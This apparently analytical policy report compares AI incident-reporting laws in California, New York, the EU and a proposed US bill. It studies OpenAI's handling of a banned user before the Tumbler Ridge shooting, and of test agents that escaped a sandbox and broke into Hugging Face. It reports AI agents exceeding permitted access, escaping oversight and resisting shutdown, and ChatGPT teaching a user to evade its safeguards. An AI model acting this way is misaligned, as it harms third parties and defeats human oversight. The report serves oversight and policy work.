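If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be an agency other than the Office of Emergency Services, such as the police, which helps if someone has to go to a particular address at once. But a lab that hasn't planned for this will have to choose an agency during the emergency.

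Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, the larger companies also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state could therefore learn about some models before their release, but a summary sent at the end of March might describe a model the lab had been using since January.

SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on each new frontier model, but the lab can publish it on launch day and doesn't have to give advance notice of the release. The larger companies must include a summary of their risk assessments in the report.

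Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may still send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Companies below the threshold must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

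### Protection for whistleblowers

California also has no routine way to discover that a required report was not filed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company who can address the problem, but the list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although it receives incident reports. The larger developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to their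 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who came across a concealed incident while working on something else would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

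### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended text of the act, uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, so it has the same gap. The act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

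In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report, counted from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't finish its own investigation before telling anyone, as AveXis did with Zolgensma. New York also copies California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

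New York comes closer than California to requiring liaisons. Each large developer must file a statement naming a first, second and third contact to answer questions from the office or other government bodies. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The office keeps the contact details private. But New York doesn't have to name a contact of its own, and neither state sets a deadline for officials to respond to an incident report.

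Large developers will share the office's operating costs. This should make it easier to hire staff, although the FDA also collects industry fees and still had job cuts in 2025.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, but the office can share them with other government bodies. Companies also send the office summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless it agrees to a different schedule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no whistleblower chapter.

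### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before training, so the Commission could hear about a model months before its release. Neither California nor New York gets this kind of notice.

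The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out what "undue delay" means under the EU AI Act by setting reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. It also expects updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code explicitly covers the theft of model weights. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. Companies that haven't signed must still report under the Act, but they have to decide for themselves how much delay is "undue".

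Under the code, a lab also gives the AI Office a model report, which explains how the lab tested the model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report is due by release, or up to 15 business days later if the lab acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The report is useful for supervising the model after release, but it may come too late for officials to influence the release.

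EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. An amendment to the Act that took effect a week earlier postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

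### The proposed federal law

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, says the United States has no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

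The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Secretary after they know or reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. The secretary would set a faster procedure for imminent or ongoing serious harm. Commerce would have 180 days after the law passed to decide which models and companies it covers, giving particular weight to what a model can do.

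The list of reportable matters is much longer than California's. It includes:

- a model trying to deceive its testers, escape oversight or resist being shut down
- theft of model weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with building weapons such as biological ones
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research
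- near misses, where luck or an outsider prevented a serious harm that the lab's own safeguards had failed to stop

The near-miss clause is probably the best part of the bill, because it would let officials learn from a failure before it hurt anyone. The rest of the list would bring in many reports of abilities that labs already expect in each new model. Commerce would need a quick way to pick out the urgent reports, or it could overlook a warning much as the FDA overlooked Guidant's.

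Moran's bill is also meant to make reporting safer for companies. Unlike SB 53, it would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and bar governments from using the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a national security risk, which was the stated ground for the June export controls on Anthropic. The reports would also go to the department that imposed those controls. The bill would therefore protect a lab fairly well in court but give it hardly any protection against another such order.

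The secretary could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours. The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report ten days late could cost $20 million.

Members of Congress have proposed rival bills. In July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, prepared an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be shut down, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois and create a confidential federal channel open to developers and the public. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical post on the forum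 LessWrong, the bill does not protect whistleblowers, so an employee could use the channel and then lose their job.

### The deadlines side by side

The table lists the deadlines in each law, in the EU's code and in Moran's bill. Deadlines in days are calendar days.

| Source of the duty | What the lab reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
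| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
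| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule |
| EU, AI Act | Model that reaches the systemic-risk threshold, or will | European Commission | 2 weeks at most |
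| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay |
| EU, code of practice | Model report | AI Office | By release |
| EU, code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU, code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU, code of practice | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
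| EU, code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Any matter on the bill's list | Commerce Secretary | 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm |

### Stolen weights on a Friday

In a hypothetical case, a large lab's security team discovers at 10 a.m. on Friday 8 January 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The lab trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, operates in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's code of practice. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

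The lab doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York, because the theft hasn't caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The 24-hour rules don't apply either, since they cover only critical safety incidents. Under the EU's code, the lab must give the AI Office an initial report by Wednesday 13 January. If Moran's bill were law, the lab would have to give the Commerce Secretary one by Friday 15 January.

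So an American company might have to report the theft of its model to the European Union but not to any American authority. A sensible lab would call the FBI anyway, and it may have promised to notify the federal government promptly of such incidents. But the state laws exist for companies that might not report voluntarily.

At noon on Monday 1 February, the lab learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital and that a patient has died as a result. The theft now counts as a critical safety incident in both states. The lab must report it to New York by noon on Thursday 4 February, 27 days after discovering the theft, and to California by Tuesday 16 February, 39 days after discovering it. If the attack is continuing and other patients are in danger, the lab must tell an appropriate authority by noon on Tuesday 2 February. It would also report the death to the AI Office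 by 11 February, or by 3 February if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work.

By then the thieves have had more than three weeks to copy the weights and hide their tracks. California and New York could fix this by removing the requirement that a theft result in death or injury. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already uses a wider definition, which includes thefts that cause only damage to or loss of property.

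### What has happened in practice

In the law's first year, California's reporting threshold was too high to cover several escapes by AI models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, which didn't meet the threshold either.

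A month later OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover a case like Hugging Face's, but not the theft of a lab's own weights.

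The state has since gone further, at least on paper. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to draw up recommendations, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The results include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

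Most of this would need new legislation, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. The shutdown power could also make labs more reluctant to report anything they don't have to. They already have some reason for caution, because California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

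The public can't yet tell how much labs use the California channel. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through a portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Starting 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires annual summaries of the incidents the office reviews, without company names. New York's equivalent requirement starts a year later. Even then, a summary with no incidents could mean that none occurred, that none met the threshold or that companies failed to report them.

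The most thorough study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published on 10 November. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and that early choices about which companies to cover and how to triage incident information will shape the state's oversight for years.

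This seems right, but gathering evidence works only if the interesting cases are reported to the state, and the best-known cases in 2026 did not have to be. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that others should follow.

The study's list of contributors also suggests that these offices will be hard to staff, because states are hiring from the same small group of experts as the companies whose reports they will read. One author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office understand technical reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

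### Can one report serve several offices?

A common objection to overlapping laws is that they waste a lab's effort during an emergency. In the hospital example, the lab might have to write to the police, New York, Brussels and California within about two weeks, each on a different deadline. The people who know most about the theft would be answering officials' questions when they should be helping to stop the attack. Wiley's lawyers describe New York's law as another unique state standard, even though its definitions match California's.

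The paperwork needn't take long. California and New York ask for the same four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. One page could currently serve both offices. Reports under the EU's code cover more, such as the harm done and the lab's response, but much of that can follow in updates. A lab could prepare the form in advance, fill in what it knows on the first day and send it to every office at once, without waiting for the later deadlines.

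The states also allow for a single federal report. Each lets its office accept a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document in place of its own incident rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy when the report goes to the federal government. Moran's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours, so New York probably couldn't accept it unless Commerce chose a shorter one.

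American officials may not want a lab to send Brussels the details of an unpatched security flaw, so the shared form should leave out anything that would help an attacker. The four offices that receive the form could also each call the lab with their own questions, unless they agree beforehand that one will ask for all of them.

Some duplication is worth keeping, since one office may notice a report that another has left unread. With a prepared form, filing the extra reports would probably take a lab a few hours. The gaps in the state laws are more serious, because if a theft goes unreported for three weeks, officials have no chance to warn a hospital at risk.

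## OpenAI's incidents of 2026, a shooting in Canada and the Hugging Face breach

The reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly concern what a lab's models do. But a lab can also have information about a user that the police would want. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over violent chats but didn't tell the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people.

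In July 2026 OpenAI had its own failure to report after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who decided whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to alert the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The reviewers found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. But the reviewers didn't see "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's test for alerting the police.

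About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the chats, and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) also describes a debate among staff.

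On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then shot herself. Five of the dead were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). It's unclear which day OpenAI called or whom it reached. After the shooter's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that to the police too. On 21 February it confirmed that staff had considered a referral in 2025, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

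### What OpenAI promised Canada

On Tuesday 24 February O'Leary and six colleagues met Canadian ministers in Ottawa. The ministers later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Two days later O’Leary wrote to Solomon that OpenAI would:

- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked
- keep revising its criteria for referrals with the government and outside experts
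- get better at detecting banned users who come back
- periodically check how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence

The direct contact is close to a liaison, but the letter names no person, police force or starting date, so an employee worried about a user on a Saturday night still has to work out whether to call RCMP headquarters or a police station near the user's home.

Other Canadian officials used formal powers. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's chats. The commissioner's office says OpenAI didn't comply, so it opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the documents in September. By 30 October OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. The province also sued OpenAI in California on 21 September.

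A police contact would not have helped the commissioner, who is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour.

Journalists have since reported more about the chats. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American reporter's finding that the chatbot taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a further allegation that ChatGPT engaged in violent fantasies with the shooter in the months before the attack. If those chats took place after the ban, they were presumably on the second account, and catching the returning user might have mattered as much as the decision about the first account.

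### How low should the threshold be?

OpenAI defends a high threshold on privacy grounds. Edelson notes that the company told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. In the letter, O'Leary adds that the company has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of its hundreds of millions of users.

This argument is stronger than it may sound after a mass shooting, because many people write crime fiction, vent their anger or describe thoughts they will never act on. Suppose a lab's reviewers see 1,000 alarming accounts in one country in a year, and one belongs to a future attacker. If the lab refers them all and the police visit every user, they will visit 999 people who would have hurt nobody. Some of those people may then stop confiding in anyone, including a chatbot that could have pointed them to a helpline.

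British Columbia replies in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). We can't know whether this is true. The police would have received a report of violent chats more than seven months before the attack, and OpenAI's reviewers had found no imminent plan in them. But the police could have compared the report with anything they already knew about the user, which OpenAI couldn't do. They also don't have to visit everyone a lab refers.

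OpenAI provided the best evidence that the old threshold was too high. O'Leary wrote that under its current rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The new criteria allow for a user who may be dangerous but never mentions a target, a weapon or a time.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had probably begun loosening them before the shooting. She didn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A lab that loosens its criteria should recheck its recent bans, and doing so would probably take its reviewers a few days.

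A lab could also refer an account to the police whenever its trained reviewers seriously disagree about it. This would cause some false alarms, but far fewer than referring every violent chat, and it would probably have led to a referral in this case.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test of an unreleased model's hacking skills. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June, and the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion.

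| Date | What OpenAI knew and did | What Hugging Face knew and did | What governments had heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees a test agent using the internet without permission | Not yet affected | No notice on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | Not yet affected | No notice on record |
| 5 July | Opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing | Not yet affected | No notice on record |
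| 9–13 July | Unaware of the attack | Agents break in | Date of first report unclear |
| 16 July | Still unaware of its role | Discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | Law enforcement has Hugging Face's report |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads to an investigation, which links the agents to Hugging Face | Already investigating the attack | No notice from OpenAI on record |
| 21 July | Publicly admits its role | Knows whose agents they were | Can read OpenAI's statement |
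| 23 July | Investigating | Investigating | A White House official says the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has been briefed |

Hugging Face promptly told law enforcement, though its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't name the agencies. Reuters' sources said someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Much of the break-in took place on a Saturday and Sunday, so Hugging Face may have had few responders on duty at weekends.

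It's much less clear when OpenAI told a government. Its first public statement, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), describes contact with its own safety committee, Hugging Face and the maker of a flawed piece of software, but doesn't mention notifying a government. The longer account of 26 August doesn't either, even though CAISI had an agreement to test OpenAI's models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That account includes no date or agency names. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the incident to federal authorities.

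Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) shows that the White House knew about the breach by 23 July. But the adviser, Kratsios, could have heard about it from his own staff, who could have read about it in the news by then.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

The breach fell below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

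Officials would not necessarily have learned much sooner under a wider law. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of learning that its agents had attacked another company, the deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the day it told the public. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI had warnings but didn't understand them. The people who saw an agent reach the internet in May were not the ones who handled the incident on 5 July, and the leaders of that response didn't know how far the problem went. There was a similar gap in knowledge between Guidant's engineers and managers.

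For OpenAI to have to report earlier, the law would need to cover the escape itself, before the agents harmed anyone. That could produce many reports. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). A workable compromise might be to require a short note when an agent gets unauthorised internet access and a full report when it enters someone else's systems.

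A rule about new releases would not have covered the breach either. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A government that a lab contacts only before launches would have had no reason to expect to hear about it.

Governments could also have contacted the labs. By 16 July, law enforcement had Hugging Face's report of an attack by an AI agent. An official with a list of liaisons could have asked each large lab that day to check its tests. OpenAI's agents were moving through OpenAI's own network until 19 July, so a quick check might have stopped them up to three days earlier. OpenAI could have checked without being asked, since Hugging Face's disclosure was public.

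### What changed after the breach

OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed some of its training. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its summary of the changes, OpenAI promises clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test, but the summary doesn't include a step for telling a government.

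Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for information. In August a coalition of states demanded answers, and Alabama then opened its own investigation. OpenAI said it would share its technical report with relevant government authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

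Some officials seem to have misunderstood what happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, though the company says it never planned to release the prototype. A one-page factual notice to the states in July could have prevented this confusion.

On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called its handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report left out important details, Axios reported. The same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cyber agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

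Outside investigators could not determine when OpenAI should have acted. The company let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but the nonprofits agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, then sued it on 16 November. He alleges that it answered the subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with his office. In a dispute like this, a lab that has already sent officials a dated account will find it easier to show that it cooperated.

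### Why one inbox may not serve both

A referral to the police contains a named user's private messages, so as few officials as possible should see it. Those officials need to be able to check police records and send someone to the user's home if necessary. A report about escaped agents contains details of security flaws, which a cyber agency can use to warn other companies. If both went to the same inbox, software testers could read a teenager's chats, and an urgent report about a breach could get lost among hundreds of referrals.

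The lab also needs different people for each decision. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases involving users, but they can't judge whether an agent has escaped. The team that ran a failed test understands it best but has a reason to play it down, so someone outside that team should decide whether to report it.

Labs also risk more when they report their own breaches than when they refer a user, because they may be giving evidence against themselves rather than acting as a witness. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A lab's lawyers will want to check every sentence of a report to the FBI. A cyber agency that doesn't prosecute companies may get a first warning sooner, especially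 if confidentiality terms limit who else can use the information.

Cal OES's portal takes incident reports from labs and was not built for referrals about users. An OpenAI employee worried about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 would have needed to contact a police officer in Canada.

Some cases will still need to go to both the police and government testers. If ChatGPT did teach the shooter to get around its safeguards, the police needed to know about the user, and the testers about the weakness. The lab's two liaisons should therefore be able to reach each other quickly, so that one can send the police the user's name and chats while the other sends the testers a description of the weakness without the name.

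## Planning the contact around one release

Among the earlier cases, only the FDA's scheduled drug meetings combined a named contact, timely notice, an escalation path, a shared record and legal power. In the table, "timely notice" means officials heard early enough to act.

| Case | Named contact | Timely notice | Escalation path | Shared record | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
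| Guidant | Unclear | No | Weak inside the company | Misleading reports | Yes |
| AveXis | Probably | No | Not used in time | None until June 2019 | Yes |
| Aduhelm | Yes | Yes | Sceptics lost their place | Incomplete | Yes |
| Elevidys | Probably | From Sarepta, not from the FDA | None for informal requests | Mostly press releases | Yes, but the FDA only asked |
| GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Yes | None known | None public | Not used |
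| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None agreed, as far as is known | Before launch, but apparently not about the jailbreak | None | None that both sides accept | Yes, export controls |
| Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI | Unclear | None known | None known | None public | No |
| Tumbler Ridge | No | No | Only inside OpenAI | None before the shooting | No duty to report |
| Hugging Face breach | None known | No | No step for telling a government | OpenAI's public account | No duty to report |

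Legal power alone didn't produce good contact. The FDA could punish Guidant and AveXis, yet both reported problems to it late. The escalation path is the part most often missing, probably because a lab and a government can handle many ordinary releases without needing one.

### From 60 days before to 30 days after

Suppose a large American lab plans to release a model to the public on Tuesday 4 May 2027. Trusted partners get it 13 days earlier, on Wednesday 21 April. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with the model before partners get it, so American testers start on Monday 22 March. British testers start two weeks later.

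The US government first has to choose one office to receive the lab's messages. This plan uses CAISI because it already has agreements with the labs, although the NSA could also do it. Without a single office, the lab will hear from several agencies that may disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", and a lab can't do that for the government.

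| Day | Date | From | To | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | Fri 5 March | Lab's liaison | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | Planned dates, what the model does much better than the last one, whether the lab will publish the weights, and a request for the NSA's view on whether this is a covered frontier model |
| −55 | Wed 10 March | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | Lab's liaison | Confirmation, names of deputies, which agencies want access, and any early answer from the NSA |
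| −50 | Mon 15 March | All three liaisons | Each other | Signed terms on who may see the results, which findings would justify a pause, and how long a pause may last |
| −43 | Mon 22 March | Lab's safety staff | US testers | The launch version, a version with reduced safeguards, the lab's own test results and a proposed list of partners |
| −29 | Mon 5 April | Lab's safety staff | UK AISI testers | Both versions and the lab's test results |
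| −22 | Mon 12 April | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | Lab's liaison | First findings, with the evidence for each. CAISI also answers on each proposed partner |
| −14 | Tue 20 April | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | Lab's liaison | Final findings, including any disagreement among the testers |
| −13 | Wed 21 April | Lab | Trusted partners | The model. The CAISI liaison gets the final list of partners |
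| −7 | Tue 27 April | Lab's liaison | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | Repairs and other changes since the tests, and the rota for the first weekend |
| 0 | Tue 4 May | Lab | Both liaisons, the EU's AI Office and the public | Confirmation of the launch, and the published report on the model |
| 1–7 | 5–11 May | Lab's liaison | CAISI and UK AISI liaisons | A daily note on serious jailbreaks and misuse, even if there were none |
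| 30 | Thu 3 June | All three liaisons | Each other | A meeting on what went wrong and which promises are still open, with minutes within two days |

A busy lab would most like to skip the 15 March message. In June 2026 Anthropic and US officials apparently had no agreed list of findings that would justify a pause, so they argued after the launch about what should count. Agreeing on the list is easier before anyone knows the test results.

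The government should also answer requests to join the partner list in writing and give a reason for each refusal. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other's. Having to give reasons would make this harder to do quietly.

### Changes that need fresh notice

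A model described in a March notice may have changed by May. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier models, has a useful starting definition of a "substantial modification". A change in how a developer deploys a model qualifies if it is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of its weights.

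For this plan, the lab would send fresh notice if it:

- trained the model further and its scores on tests of dangerous abilities rose noticeably
- weakened or removed a safeguard
- let the model do something new, such as browse the internet or run its own code
- added partners, or offered the model in another country
- decided to publish the weights
- brought the release forward

A later date, a new price or a repair that only tightens a safeguard would need just a line in the next routine message.

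The length of the fresh notice should depend on the change. Three working days are probably enough for a new partner, and this rule would have covered the 50 or so organisations Anthropic added to its Mythos list. Further training might need ten, so that testers can repeat their most worrying tests. A decision to publish the weights should restart the timetable, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

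### Deputies, nights and a secure line

The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to give the government a first, second and third contact, as New York's law does. The bill would not require the government to name anyone in return. In this plan, each side names three people, one of whom is always on call.

A deputy needs the authority to act without the liaison. If the deputy can only take a message and look for the liaison, a report that arrives at night will wait until morning. Time zones make this worse, since 5 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco is 1 a.m. on Saturday in London. The liaisons should test each other's phone numbers with an unannounced call every month, because people change jobs and phones.

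An ordinary phone call is fine for asking someone to come to the secure line. Jailbreak prompts and any attack code should go only through an encrypted system that both sides have already used. The lab's liaison and at least one deputy also need security clearances and access to a classified phone.

### Who may speak for the lab

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

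The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to study the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

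They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In it they wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

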